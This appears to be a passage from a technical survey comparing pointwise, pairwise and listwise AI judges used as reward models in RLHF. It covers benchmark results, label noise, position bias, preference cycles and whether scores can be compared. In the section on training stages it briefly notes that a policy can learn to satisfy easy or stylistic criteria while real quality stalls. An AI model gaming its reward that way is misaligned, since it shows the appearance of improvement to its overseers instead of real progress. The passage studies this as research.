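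For reinforcement learning, Jian and colleagues kept only pairs that another model ordered correctly in one to six of eight attempts. This favours hard pairs, while IRPM's filter favours pairs with a clear human preference. A pair can be both, since people may strongly prefer a correct proof to a flawed one even if a model struggles to tell them apart.

Some preference labels will be wrong, and a threshold reward partly protects against them. If the judge clearly separates two responses and the label is reversed, every sampled judgment fails the threshold. The rewards are then equal, so the advantages are zero and the label has no effect. A Bradley–Terry loss, by contrast, has its largest gradient when the model's scores strongly contradict the label.

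Jian and colleagues tested the effect of label errors by reversing preference labels at random. With 10 to 20% of labels reversed, PaTaRM's peak accuracy was slightly higher than with clean labels, while a Bradley–Terry model's peak declined. With half the labels reversed, the Bradley–Terry model and a pairwise generative judge both fell to chance, but PaTaRM's accuracy dropped and then recovered. At that level the labels contain no information about which response is better, so the recovery suggests that PaTaRM retained its existing ability rather than learning from the labels.

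### How J1 uses the same pairs for both kinds of judging

J1, from Meta, uses a simpler pointwise reward. The trainer splits each preference pair into two separate inputs, and the judge scores each response from 0 to 10. Both judgments receive a reward of 1 if the preferred response scores higher.

This makes the reward depend on a single opposing score. If the trainer paired the judgments in the earlier example in the order listed, the rejected response's score of 7 would get a reward of 1 because it was paired with an 8. Its score of 6 would get 0 because it was paired with another 6, even though a lower score is better for a rejected response. IRPM's AUC reward instead compares each score with all four opposing scores, so the 7 gets 0.25 and the 6 gets 0.75. With random pairing, J1's reward has the same average as the AUC reward but varies more.

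J1 also needs no human preference labels. Whitehouse and colleagues built about 22,000 pairs in which one answer should be worse by construction. For 17,000 everyday prompts, a language model altered the instruction and answered the altered version, which gave a plausible answer to the wrong request. For 5,000 mathematics problems, the worse answer was a solution that reached the wrong result. Such pairs are easy to produce, but they train the judge to detect particular kinds of failure and may help less with matters of taste, such as which of two good stories people would enjoy more.

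Whitehouse and colleagues trained pointwise and pairwise judges on the same pairs. When the pairwise judge also gave scores, the gaps between its scores for good and bad responses were larger than the pointwise judge's. They suggest that fine distinctions are harder to learn when the judge sees only one response at a time. The pointwise judge wrote less, about 300 to 400 tokens per judgment compared with around 500 for most pairwise versions.

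The 2026 conference version of *J1* includes J1-Qwen-32B, a single model trained on both pointwise and pairwise judging, still with synthetic data. Whitehouse, Wang and colleagues (2026) report that it outperformed judges trained on either task alone. One possible reason is that the model learns from direct comparisons which differences between responses matter, and this also helps it score a single response.

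TIR-Judge (2025), which Song and colleagues use as a pointwise baseline, adds a tool instead of a second judging task. It learns through reinforcement learning to run code when it judges a response. This can help it check a calculation or a program, which can often be verified without comparing it to another response.

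## How much accuracy does pointwise scoring give up?

When researchers train pointwise and pairwise judges on the same data from the same base model, the pointwise judge is usually one or two percentage points less accurate on average. The gap is larger on some benchmarks and reversed on others, and it depends on how the test treats ties and verdicts that change with the order of the answers. Seeing both answers helps a judge most when the answers differ mainly in quality, but it can hurt when the worse answer has the more appealing style.

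### What the benchmarks measure

Most reward-model benchmarks consist of prompts with two answers each and a label for the better one. A judge's accuracy is the share of pairs on which it agrees with the label.

| Benchmark | Contents | Task |
|---|---|---|
| RewardBench | About 3,000 pairs covering chat, safety and reasoning | Pick the better of two |
| RM-Bench | About 4,000 samples with subtle errors and differences in style | Pick the better of two |
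| JudgeBench | 350 hard pairs on knowledge, reasoning, maths and coding | Pick the correct one of two |
| PPE Preference | 10,200 pairs of chatbot answers with human votes | Predict the vote |
| PPE Correctness | 12,700 pairs from tests with checkable answers | Pick the correct one of two |
| RewardBench 2 | 1,865 prompts, most with four answers | Pick the correct one of four |

PPE stands for Preference Proxy Evaluations. The two-answer format suits a pairwise judge, which only has to pick the better answer, while a pointwise judge may give both answers the same score. Song and colleagues count such a tie as half a point, the average score for a random guess.

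*RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) uses four answers per prompt instead of two, which lowers the score for guessing from 50% to 25%. It also adds prompts with several right answers, such as naming a colour of the rainbow. On these, a reward model should score every right answer above every wrong one without strongly preferring one right answer to another. This can't be checked for a judge that only names a winner, because it gives no scores. Malik and colleagues had each generative judge rate the answers separately and also pick the best of all four, then reported whichever result was better. Their leaderboard therefore doesn't show how much the format affects accuracy, although they found that separate ratings often tied.

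### Judges trained on the same data

Song and colleagues provide the most direct comparison. They trained four reward models from Qwen3-32B on the same 21,000 or so preference pairs:

| Reward model | RM-Bench | JudgeBench | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pairwise generative judge | 84.3% | 71.1% | 77.7% |
| IRPM (pointwise generative judge) | 79.6% | 74.6% | 77.1% |
| Bradley–Terry scalar model | 74.3% | 68.9% | 71.6% |
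| Score regression | 70.7% | 67.1% | 68.9% |

The 0.6-point difference between the two generative judges combines a clear pairwise lead on RM-Bench with a pointwise lead on JudgeBench. The RM-Bench lead is hard to attribute to chance in a test of that size. Chance could easily produce the JudgeBench lead, which is 12 of 350 pairs. Both generative judges beat the scalar model by more than five points, so on these tests writing out a judgment mattered more than seeing both answers.

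Averaging two scores per response almost closes the gap with the pairwise judge on RM-Bench. When Song and colleagues did this, IRPM's accuracy rose from 79.6% to 84.0%. Fewer ties explain only part of the gain. The tie rate fell by 3.6 points, and because a tie already earns half credit, breaking those ties could add at most 1.8 points. At least 2.6 points must have come from pairs that single scores had put in the wrong order. The pairwise judge might also improve with repeated sampling, so this result doesn't show that the two formats would be equally accurate if both used it.

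In another experiment, Song and colleagues trained 8-billion-parameter judges with the same number of sampled judgments per training pair. The table shows the judges' average accuracy on RM-Bench and JudgeBench.

| Judgments per training pair | Pairwise | IRPM | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 73.5% | 71.6% | 1.9 |
| 8 | 74.9% | 74.0% | 0.9 |
| 16 | 75.1% | 73.7% | 1.4 |

The pairwise judge leads in every row. Both judges make the same number of judgments, but the pairwise judge may use more computation because it reads two responses for each one.

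### How the scoring rule changes the result

Whitehouse and colleagues also trained pointwise and pairwise versions of J1 on the same synthetic pairs and concluded that the pointwise version was better. They counted a pairwise judge as correct only if it picked the right answer in both orders, and a pointwise judge as correct only if it scored the right answer higher, so a tie was wrong.

Their figures also allow a more lenient comparison, which averages the pairwise judge's accuracy over the two orders and gives a pointwise tie half credit:

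| Judge size and test | Pairwise, strict | Pointwise, strict | Pairwise, lenient | Pointwise, lenient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8B, PPE Correctness | 39.1% | 53.8% | 58.8% | 58.5% |
| 8B, JudgeBench | 42.0% | 57.7% | 57.3% | 61.7% |
| 70B, PPE Correctness | 61.2% | 65.0% | 72.6% | 71.9% |
| 70B, JudgeBench | 60.0% | 60.0% | 70.8% | 68.3% |

On PPE Correctness, the smaller pointwise judge leads by almost 15 points under the strict rule and trails by 0.3 points under the lenient one. The strict rule favours pointwise judging because it requires the pairwise judge to be right in both orders. Random guessing would meet that requirement only 25% of the time, while random pointwise scores without ties would be right 50% of the time.

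The lenient rule has the opposite weakness. As Bai and colleagues point out, a pair scores exactly 50% when the verdict depends on the order, so the average can hide how often this happens. The smaller pairwise J1 averages 58.8% on PPE Correctness, but its verdict changes with the order on 36.8% of pairs. Training it with a reward for being right in both orders reduced that share to 28.7% and raised its strict accuracy to 43.9%, still well below the pointwise version's.

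For RLHF, the better rule depends on the comparison schedule. In a round robin that judges each pair in both orders, conflicting verdicts count as a tie, so the lenient rule is a reasonable guide. If the judge sees each pair only once, the order of the responses determines some of the winners, and those errors directly affect the rewards.

### Comparisons across papers

Comparing results from different papers makes the pointwise deficit look larger. Song and colleagues set IRPM beside J1-Qwen-32B, the version of J1 trained on both kinds of judging:

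| Judge | RM-Bench | JudgeBench | RewardBench | PPE | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IRPM-32B, one score | 79.6% | 74.6% | 87.3% | 67.2% | 77.2% |
| IRPM-32B, eight votes | 84.8% | 77.7% | 91.2% | 71.7% | 81.4% |
| J1-Qwen-32B | 90.3% | 71.4% | 93.6% | 71.8% | 81.8% |

With eight votes, IRPM almost matches J1's average, but J1 remains 5.5 points ahead on RM-Bench. IRPM leads on JudgeBench, possibly because Whitehouse and colleagues use the strict rule for that benchmark, while Song and colleagues give ties half credit. Switching to the lenient rule raises the 70-billion-parameter J1's JudgeBench score by almost 11 points, and a much smaller increase would put J1-Qwen-32B ahead of IRPM.

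The judges also differ in training data and method, and the same judge can get very different scores in different papers. The pairwise judge RRM-32B scores 75.3% on PPE Correctness in Song and colleagues' table, but it scored 67.9% when Hu, He and colleagues (2026) tested it themselves in *CE-RM*. That 7.4-point difference is larger than the gap between IRPM and J1.

CE-RM-4B, a pointwise judge from Hu and colleagues, scores 79.8% on RM-Bench and 73.7% on JudgeBench, about the same as IRPM-32B, which has eight times as many parameters. Several pairwise judges with 32 billion parameters scored lower when Hu and colleagues retested them, including RISE-Judge-32B, with 72.3% on RM-Bench and 66.3% on JudgeBench. A well-trained pointwise judge can therefore beat a much larger pairwise one, but this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of pointwise versus pairwise scoring.

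The choice of model can matter far more than the format. Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, tested 21 general-purpose models as pairwise judges and found that accuracy on JudgeBench ranged from 64.5% for Qwen 3 8B to 96.4% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. They didn't test them as pointwise judges, so the results don't show how much accuracy the strongest models would lose by scoring answers separately.

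### Why seeing both answers helps

A pairwise judge doesn't need a fixed scale because it only has to decide which of two answers is better. *UniCreative* (2026), which describes a pairwise judge for creative writing, argues that a score of 8 out of 10 is ambiguous without something to compare it with. Comparison also shows the judge where the answers differ. If two solutions to a problem give different results, at least one is wrong, and the judge can check the step where they diverge. A pointwise judge that sees only the wrong solution may miss the error.

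A simple model shows how much a shared standard could help. Suppose one answer is truly one point better, and the judge's score for each has a random error with a standard deviation σ of 1. If the errors have a correlation of ρ, the difference between the scores has a standard deviation of:

σ × √(2(1 − ρ))

With separate calls and independent errors, the standard deviation of the score difference is 1.41, and the judge puts the better answer first 76% of the time if the errors follow a normal distribution. If the judge scores both answers in one call and reads the question too strictly, it lowers both scores, and that part of the error cancels. If the correlation between the errors is ρ = 0.5, the standard deviation falls to 1 and accuracy rises to 84%. Averaging two independent pointwise scores for each answer has the same effect, which may be why a second vote helped IRPM so much on RM-Bench.

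Hu and colleagues found another way to make the standard more consistent. They had Qwen3-Max score answers separately, with one of three instructions:

| Instruction | RewardBench | RewardBench 2 | RM-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score the answer directly | 90.0% | 76.7% | 79.8% |
| Write criteria after seeing the answer, then score it | 90.3% | 78.8% | 81.5% |
| Write criteria from the prompt alone, then use them for every answer | 90.6% | 79.8% | 83.0% |

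Shared criteria worked best on all three benchmarks. They beat criteria written separately for each answer by 0.3 points on RewardBench (two answers per prompt), 1.0 on RewardBench 2 (four) and 1.5 on RM-Bench (six). The gain grew with the number of answers, though the benchmarks differ in other ways too. The results suggest that a pointwise judge can recover some accuracy without seeing the answers together. Writing the shared criteria for a group of 16 answers takes one extra call.

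Coarse scores are a bigger problem for a judge without special training. *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (2026) tests GPT-5 on 7,000 pairs, once with separate scores from 0 to 100 and once with a direct comparison that allowed ties. In 3,662 of the pairs, GPT-5 gave both answers the same score although one was better according to the reference labels. When it compared the answers in those pairs directly, it chose one 97.9% of the time, with an accuracy of 78.5%. IRPM tied on only 8.2% of test pairs. GPT-5's share of ties is probably not typical, because the researchers selected the 7,000 pairs by category instead of purely at random.

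### When comparison makes a judge less accurate

Comparison also draws attention to differences that don't matter. *The Comparative Trap* (Jeong, Park and colleagues, 2024) tested the same models as pointwise and pairwise judges on MT-Bench, which contains ordinary chatbot answers with human preferences, and on LLMBar-Adversarial. In each of LLMBar-Adversarial's 319 pairs, one answer follows the instruction and the other doesn't but looks better.

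| Judge | MT-Bench, pointwise | MT-Bench, pairwise | LLMBar, pointwise | LLMBar, pairwise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 51.6% | 60.7% | 52.4% | 36.1% |
| GPT-4o mini | 61.7% | 67.2% | 78.1% | 68.0% |
| GPT-4 | 54.6% | 67.9% | 82.8% | 77.7% |
| GPT-4o | 52.3% | 69.4% | 87.8% | 85.9% |

Pairwise judging was more accurate than pointwise scoring for every model on MT-Bench, but less accurate for every model on LLMBar. The MT-Bench gap may be exaggerated because people could call a tie, which a pointwise judge could match only by giving both answers the same score. Ties might also explain why GPT-4o did worse than GPT-4o mini at pointwise scoring. On LLMBar, the pointwise advantage shrank from 16 points for the weakest model to 2 for the strongest, so it may be smaller still for newer models.

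Jeong and colleagues compare the pairwise judge to an interviewer who hires the more fluent speaker over the more technically skilled candidate. They read 100 explanations that had led to wrong pairwise verdicts, and 64 of them correctly described what was wrong with the worse answer. In those cases the judge identified the fault but gave it too little weight.

The proposed remedy, PREPAIR, has the judge write notes on each answer separately and then compare the answers using both sets of notes. This raised GPT-4o mini's accuracy on LLMBar from 68.0% to 78.1%, but lowered it on MT-Bench from 67.2% to 64.1%. GPT-4o's accuracy hardly changed on either. A round robin of 16 responses takes 120 comparisons, and the notes add 16 calls because the judge can reuse each response's notes in every comparison.

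Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues (2025), in *Pairwise or Pointwise?*, tested whether changing only an answer's style could reverse a model's preference. They recorded which of two MT-Bench answers each of four open models preferred. Another model then rewrote the losing answer to sound more assertive, more complex or more flattering, with instructions to leave the facts and any errors unchanged. The rewrite reversed the preference in about 35% of pairwise comparisons, but in only about 9% of comparisons when the models scored each answer separately from 1 to 7.

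A second experiment used prompts with three formatting rules that a program could check. When two answers followed all the rules and differed only in style, pointwise judges gave them the same score in 85% to 93% of cases. Pairwise judges declared a tie in only 2% to 7%, although the prompt allowed ties. The researchers then made one answer break one, two or three rules. Both kinds of judge usually identified the better answer. But when the worse answer also sounded assertive, pairwise accuracy fell sharply, especially for one or two broken rules, while pointwise accuracy barely changed.

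The second experiment is stronger evidence than the first because it has a known right answer. On MT-Bench, a clearer or more confident rewrite may be better for the reader, so a reversed preference isn't always a mistake. A pointwise judge that often gives equal scores will also produce few reversals, since a change from losing to tying doesn't count as one. But insensitivity can't fully explain the low number of reversals, because the pointwise judges did detect broken rules.

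Neither study establishes how a modern generative reward model would behave. Tripathi and colleagues took verdicts and scores from token probabilities, without written reasoning, and their largest judges were Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen2.5 72B. By contrast, Song and colleagues' pairwise judge beat IRPM by 4.7 points on RM-Bench, which deliberately includes distracting differences in style. Training a pairwise judge to reason before its verdict may make it much less vulnerable to such distractions, but none of these experiments tests that directly.

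A pairwise verdict can also exaggerate a small difference. In *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026), GPT-4o mini's separate scores for two sets of answers differed by an average of 0.19 points out of 10, and GPT-4.1 mini's by 0.36. Neither difference was statistically significant, but both models still picked winners in direct comparisons, and their choices often changed when they were asked again. A tie would have been more informative in such cases. In the GPT-5 experiment, however, ties hid differences the judge could detect, so neither a tie nor a win reliably shows how close two answers are.

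### How common is position bias?

Norman and colleagues showed each model every MT-Bench pair in both orders and measured position bias as how far the first answer's share of wins was from 50%. The bias ranged from 0.2 percentage points for Gemini 2.5 Pro to 19.2 for Qwen 3 8B. It was 0.4 points for Claude Opus 4.6 but 8.3 for GPT-5.4.

These numbers understate how many verdicts depend on the order. If a judge sees a pair in both orders and prefers the same answer each time, the first position wins once and loses once. Only inconsistent pairs can therefore move the first position's share of wins away from 50%, and a given percentage of them moves it by at most half that many points. Leaving ties aside, a bias of 19.2 points means that the verdict depends on the order for at least 38% of pairs. The actual figure could be higher, because pairs where the judge favours whichever answer comes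 first cancel out pairs where it favours whichever comes second.

Asking a model the same question again doesn't reveal position bias. Qwen 3 8B and Gemini 2.5 Flash nearly always repeated their verdicts, with test–retest reliability above 0.95, yet both had position biases above 10 points.

Position bias also depends on the task. *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (2026) finds none in seven language-model judges from 2026 on fairly simple tests. But on long answers, *Benchmarking LLM-as-a-Judge for Long-Form Output Evaluation* (2026) finds that GPT-5.2 gave contradictory verdicts on 55.6% of the pairs in one dataset when the order changed. Claude Haiku 4.5 had a bias of only 4.1 points in Norman and colleagues' tests, but in *BayesJudge* (2026), which uses news summaries, it chose whichever summary came second in both orders for 794 pairs and whichever came first in both orders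 for one.

Close pairs account for most of these reversals. *Pair Difficulty Matters* (2026) compares judges' rankings of texts with human rankings. Judges' consistency on pairs that were far apart in quality had a correlation of 0.90 with how well they ranked the texts. For close pairs, the correlation was 0.25, which could easily be due to chance. A judge that is inconsistent on close pairs can therefore still produce a good ranking, provided that each response appears in enough comparisons.

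Judging more answers at once doesn't remove the effect. Yuan and Yuan (2026), in *Rotation Is Not Enough*, tested judges that saw all four answers to a RewardBench 2 prompt. The usual remedy is to rotate the list so that each answer appears in every position, but rotation never reverses the answers' cyclic order, so some order effects survive. Sets of orders that included reversals removed more of the bias with the same number of calls.

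Pointwise judges can also have order effects, caused by the layout of their prompts. *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?* (2026) examines how scores change with the order of the rubric's score options or criteria. In RLHF, the judge normally uses the same layout for every response in a group, so a layout that raises all the scores equally does no harm. But one that biases the judge towards a particular score can create ties.

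## Which scores can be compared with which?

A pointwise judge scores every response on the same numerical scale, so any two scores look comparable. Song and colleagues describe such scores as "calibrated" and "comparable across candidate sets". These terms could mean that scores are comparable within one group of responses, for the same response when it is grouped with different ones, across prompts, or across stages of training. A judge can meet one of these conditions without meeting the others.

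| What someone compares | Pointwise score | Win rate from a round robin | Listwise score or rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two responses in one group | Yes, apart from noise and ties | Yes, unless the verdicts form a cycle | Yes, but the order of the list can change the result |
| One response with different rivals | Yes | No | No |
| Responses to different prompts | Only if the judge is equally strict on both | No | Ranks no, scores doubtful |
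| Responses from different stages of training | Yes, if the judge and its instructions stay the same | No | Ranks no, scores doubtful |

### Within one group

All the responses in a group answer the same prompt, and a pointwise judge scores them with the same instructions. If the judge is unusually strict on that prompt, it should be strict with all of them, so a 7 still counts as better than a 6. But the differences in score can be very small. In tests of 12 judges, *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information* (2025) found that preferred responses often scored above 8 out of 10, while rejected ones scored only slightly lower and ties were frequent.

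Win rates from a full round robin are also comparable within the group, because any two responses face the same other opponents. But a win rate only summarises pairwise verdicts, and sometimes no set of scores can agree with all of them. A listwise judge scores the whole group in one call, so it applies the same standard to every response, although Yuan and Yuan showed that the order of the list affects the outcome.

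### Preference cycles

Suppose a judge prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A. Scores that matched these verdicts would have to satisfy s_A > s_B > s_C > s_A, which would make s_A greater than itself. The Bradley–Terry model runs into the same contradiction. In that model, the log-odds that one response beats another equal the difference between their scores, and around any loop the differences cancel:

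(s_A − s_B) + (s_B − s_C) + (s_C − s_A) = 0

In a cycle all three log-odds are positive, so they can't add up to zero. If the three preferences are equally strong, the best fit gives A, B and C the same score, and each has a win rate of one half. GRPO then gets no training signal from the three responses, even though the judge had a clear preference in every pair.

*Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) points out that a mixture of consistent rankings can produce a cycle, so a cycle doesn't have to mean that the judge's individual rankings are inconsistent. For example, a judge might put accuracy first in a third of its runs and rank the responses A, B, C. In another third it puts clarity first and ranks them B, C, A, and in the rest it puts brevity first and ranks them C, A, B. A then beats B, B beats C, and C beats A, each in two thirds of the runs.

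*Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Xu, Ruis and colleagues, 2025) measured how often cycles occur on AlpacaEval, a collection of everyday instructions. The judge compared answers from three language models at a time, seeing each pair in both orders. Tripathi and colleagues ran a similar test on another dataset, and *LFQA-HP-1M* (2026) ran one on long answers to questions. *TrustJudge* counted sets of four or five answers that contain at least one contradiction.

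| Source | Judge | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Xu and colleagues | GPT-4-Turbo | 4.0–8.5% |
| Xu and colleagues | GPT-3.5-Turbo | 20.9–22.9% |
| Tripathi and colleagues | Llama 3 70B | 7.6% |
| Tripathi and colleagues | Llama 3 8B | 10.8% |
| *LFQA-HP-1M* | GPT-4o | 4.7% |
| *LFQA-HP-1M* | Llama-4 | 12.2% |
| *LFQA-HP-1M* | Gemini-2.5 | 15.3% |
| *TrustJudge*, sets of four | Llama-3.1-70B | 7.2% |
| *TrustJudge*, sets of five | Llama-3.1-70B | 15.2% |
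| *TrustJudge*, sets of five | GPT-4o | 24.3% |

Choosing the winner of each pair at random would produce cycles in a quarter of triples, because two of the eight possible outcomes are cycles. GPT-3.5-Turbo's rate is not far from chance. GPT-4-Turbo's rate was lowest when the three models differed clearly in strength and highest when they were similar. The rate for similar models is probably the better guide for GRPO, because every response in a group comes from the same policy.

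The rates in *TrustJudge* look worse than they are because a set of four contains four triples and a set of five contains ten. If the triples were independent, Llama-3.1-70B's figures would imply a contradiction in just under 2% of triples, or about ten of the 560 in a group of 16. Most of these contradictions involve ties, such as A tying with B and B with C while A beats C. That can happen because the gaps between A and B and between B and C are too small for the judge to detect, so it does less harm to a ranking than a true cycle.

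Position bias causes only some of the cycles. Xu and colleagues still found cycles on instructions where each of GPT-4-Turbo's three verdicts was the same in both orders. Asking the judge to reason first reduced its position bias but made cycles more common. The usual rule records a tie when the verdicts from the two orders conflict. *TrustJudge* instead adds up the judge's probabilities for a win, a loss and a tie over both orders, and takes the most likely outcome. For Llama-3.1-70B, this reduced the share of five-answer sets with a contradiction from 15.2% to 4.4%.

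One set of pointwise scores can't rank answers in a cycle (A over B, B over C, C over A), because numbers always have an order. This makes the rewards consistent, but not necessarily right. If people's preferences among three answers form a cycle, the scores can't match all of them.

### When the rivals change

A pointwise judge scores each response without seeing the others, so the score can't depend on them. The advantage in GRPO does depend on them, because the trainer subtracts the group's mean score. A response that scores 7 gets a positive advantage if the others score 5 and a negative one if they score 9. But changing the other responses in the group can't reverse the order of two responses whose scores stay the same.

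With win rates, a new rival can do exactly that. Take the cycle above and add a response D that beats A but loses to B and C:

| Response | Win rate without D | Advantage | Win rate with D | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1/2 | 0 | 1/3 | −1 |
| B | 1/2 | 0 | 2/3 | 1 |
| C | 1/2 | 0 | 2/3 | 1 |
| D | – | – | 1/3 | −1 |

The verdicts between A, B and C have not changed, but the update now pushes the policy away from A, even though A beat B. *One Worse Image Flips the Winner* (Chang, Cheng et al., 2026) reports a cycle with this structure among four images that a model generated for one prompt. Adding a response that loses to all the others does not cause this problem, because it gives each of them one extra win and leaves their order and the relative gaps between them unchanged.

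Listwise judging has a more serious problem, because adding a response can change which of the others the judge prefers. Chang and colleagues tested this with judges that look at several images in one message and pick the best for a prompt. They started with the three images that people had ranked highest, then added a fourth, which had to lose to each of the top two in the judge's own pairwise comparisons, in either order. In one case, Qwen3-VL-32B picked image A from the original three but switched to image B after they added an image made for a different prompt, which the model rated 1.1 out of 10 when scoring it alone.

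To measure how often this happens, they tried up to fifty different worse images with each set, one at a time, and checked whether the winner was always the same. As a control for random variation, they repeated the test with fifty near-identical copies of a single worse image. The table shows the share of sets in which the winner depended on the added image.

| Judge | Different worse images | Near-identical copies | Difference (points) | Difference with pairwise judging (points) |
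|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 40.1% | 9.0% | 31.1 | 1.4 |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 39.5% | 17.1% | 22.4 | 1.3 |
| InternVL3.5-38B | 33.6% | 10.1% | 23.5 | 0.0 |
| Mistral-Small-3.1-24B | 45.3% | 18.1% | 27.2 | 0.3 |
| UnifiedReward-7B | 46.4% | 17.6% | 28.9 | 0.4 |

The differences of 22 to 31 points come from a search over fifty images, so they don't measure how likely one added image is to change the winner. A single worse image changed the winner about as often as a single copy or a plain grey square did. The experiment shows that the choice of worse image affects the winner more than random variation can explain.

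Averaging over several orders of the list didn't fix the problem; the difference for Qwen3-VL-32B was still 24.7 points. In the method that worked, shown in the last column, the judge saw only two images at a time, in both orders, and the results were combined with a rule that ignores clearly beaten candidates.

The effect also appears in the groups that GRPO uses. Chang and colleagues took groups of eight images from one policy and replaced an image that the judge ranked last. The choice of replacement changed the listwise winner among the other seven more often than near-identical copies did, by 17.6 percentage points, or 11.8 after averaging over eight orders. On average, the advantage changed sign for about one more of the seven images. Shuffling the list without replacing anything had a larger effect, changing the top image in 62.5% of groups and the sign of at least one advantage in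 89%.

These results concern images, and there is less evidence for text. Chang and colleagues found the same effect when one of their judges, Qwen3-VL-8B, chose between written answers to questions about pictures. In the closest test on ordinary text, Tripathi and colleagues had two Llama 3 models rank three responses, then replaced one of them. This reversed the order of the other two in 7.1% to 17.0% of cases, depending on the model and on where the replaced response appeared. They didn't measure how often the order would have changed without a meaningful replacement, or require the new response to be worse, so some of these reversals may be noise or reasonable revisions of the ranking.

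In text classification, *Does a Hosted Decision Model Respect Irrelevant Alternatives?* (2026) found that adding an option similar to the wrong answer drew probability away from that answer and so improved the odds of the right one. If listwise judges behave the same way, a good response could score lower just because the policy wrote two versions of it.

### Across prompts

A 7 for a thank-you note doesn't have to mean the same as a 7 for a mathematical proof. Because Bradley–Terry training depends only on the gap between two rewards, as *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) notes, a model trained on pairs that answer the same prompt can add a different constant for each prompt:

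(r(x, y₁) + b(x)) − (r(x, y₂) + b(x)) = r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)

Here b(x) is any amount added to the scores of all responses to prompt x. It cancels, so the training data cannot determine it.

The same is true of IRPM, whose training reward depends only on how its scores for two responses to the same prompt compare. If IRPM scored every proof two points lower, and the scores stayed within its scale, none of its training rewards would change. For pairs with a margin of zero, doubling all the gaps between scores wouldn't change the rewards either. When Song and colleagues explain why the method works, they claim only that it encourages scores that rank responses consistently "for a fixed prompt". Their broader phrase, "comparable across candidate sets", is also correct if the sets contain responses to the same prompt. Calibration across prompts would need separate evidence, which they don't provide.

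IRPM's scores probably carry some information across prompts, because its instructions describe what each part of the scale means. *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* provides supporting evidence from five other judges, whose scores all correlated more strongly with reference scores over all responses together than among responses to the same prompt. This doesn't show that the judges are well calibrated, because responses to different prompts can vary more in quality, which makes a high correlation easier to achieve.

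The same experiments show that improving one kind of comparability needn't improve another. The researchers adjusted each judge's scores with an increasing function fitted to the reference scores. This raised the overall correlation by about 23% on average but had almost no effect on how well the judges picked the best response to a prompt, because an increasing function can make two scores equal but can't reverse their order. A single function for all prompts also can't correct a judge that is too generous on some prompts and too strict on others.

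One possible remedy is to train on comparisons between responses to different prompts. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024) argues that the theory does not restrict comparisons to a single prompt, and that pairs from different prompts can produce more reliable labels because the responses tend to differ more in quality. Such pairs would also limit b(x), since the constants no longer cancel. In practice, people can say which of two proofs is better, but it is less clear what it would mean for a proof to be better than a thank-you note.

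Win rates from different prompts can't be compared as measures of quality. Each comparison is worth one point in total, so the average win rate in a group is always one half, whether the responses are all excellent or all poor. Comparing every response with an anchor from outside the group removes this fixed average, but the win rate then depends on how good the anchor is for each prompt, so scores may still not be comparable across prompts.

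### Across stages of training

If the judge and its instructions stay the same, the same text would get the same pointwise score on average at any point in training. A rising average on a fixed set of prompts then shows that the policy is producing responses the judge rates more highly, but it doesn't prove that they are better. *Tournament-GRPO* warns that the policy may learn to satisfy the easiest or most stylistic criteria, so that scores on those criteria reach the top of the scale while harder qualities stop improving. A response from late in training may then be worse than an early one with the same score.

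Scores from different judges cannot be compared. *Judging What We Cannot Solve* (2026), which tests judges on research-level mathematics, finds that different instructions change the scale of the scores but hardly affect the ranking, with correlations above 0.9. Those rankings used the average of 64 judge calls per solution, so rankings from single calls would be less stable. Two Qwen judges also gave many solutions scores near 10, while GPT-OSS judges spread their scores out. *Same Judgement, Different Scores* (2026) reports that changing only the numerical scale can substantially alter a judge's assessments, by an amount that varies between tasks.

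A model's pointwise scores and pairwise judgments are not interchangeable, because they can disagree. In *TrustJudge*'s tests, Llama-3.1-70B's separate scores on a five-point scale conflicted with its direct comparisons on 23% of pairs, and GPT-4o's on 28%. These conflicts include pairs where the scores tied but the comparison had a winner. Using expected scores on a finer scale reduced the conflict rates to 15% and 23%.

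Win rates within a group can't show whether the policy is improving, because they average one half at every step. Tournament points have a similar problem, since each response competes only with others from the current policy. *Tournament-GRPO* therefore uses its reward curve only to check that the reward calculation is working, and measures progress on a separate benchmark.

An outside anchor makes progress visible, at least until the policy beats it almost every time. But the choice of anchor can affect which version of the policy looks better. Xu and colleagues ranked 20 language models by win rate against a fixed opponent, using each of the 20 in turn as the opponent. Only 20% of the models kept the same position in all the rankings. These models were quite different from each other, so successive versions of one policy might give steadier results. Rankings from a Bradley–Terry model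 fitted to a full round robin had a slightly higher correlation with human rankings (96.4%) than rankings based on a single opponent (95.0%).

### Which uses need more than an order?

GRPO asks very little of a judge, as a small example shows. Suppose a pointwise judge scores four thank-you notes and four proofs:

| Response | Note: score | Note: advantage | Proof: score | Proof: advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
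| 1 | 8 | 1.41 | 5 | 1.41 |
| 2 | 7 | 0 | 4 | 0 |
| 3 | 7 | 0 | 4 | 0 |
| 4 | 6 | −1.41 | 3 | −1.41 |

The notes average three points more than the proofs. This could be because they are better or because the judge is stricter about proofs, but GRPO doesn't need to know, because the difference disappears when the trainer subtracts each group's mean. Only the relative sizes of the gaps within a group matter. In a group of two, as Vojnovic and Yun (2025) show in *What is the Alignment Objective of GRPO?*, the better response always gets an advantage of 1 and the other −1, however large the gap. Other uses need more:

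| Use | What has to be comparable |
|---|---|
| Picking the best of n responses | Order within one group |
| GRPO | Order and relative gaps within one group |
| GRPO without division by the standard deviation | Also the size of gaps across prompts |
| Adding the score to another reward | Also the size of gaps across prompts |
| Training with a value function | Levels across prompts, unless the value function learns to correct for them |
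| Applying one threshold, or filtering data | Levels across prompts |
| Monitoring progress | Levels across stages of training |

Without the division, prompts with widely spread scores influence the policy more. This is desirable if the spread reflects large differences in quality, but not if it only reflects how the judge tends to score those prompts.

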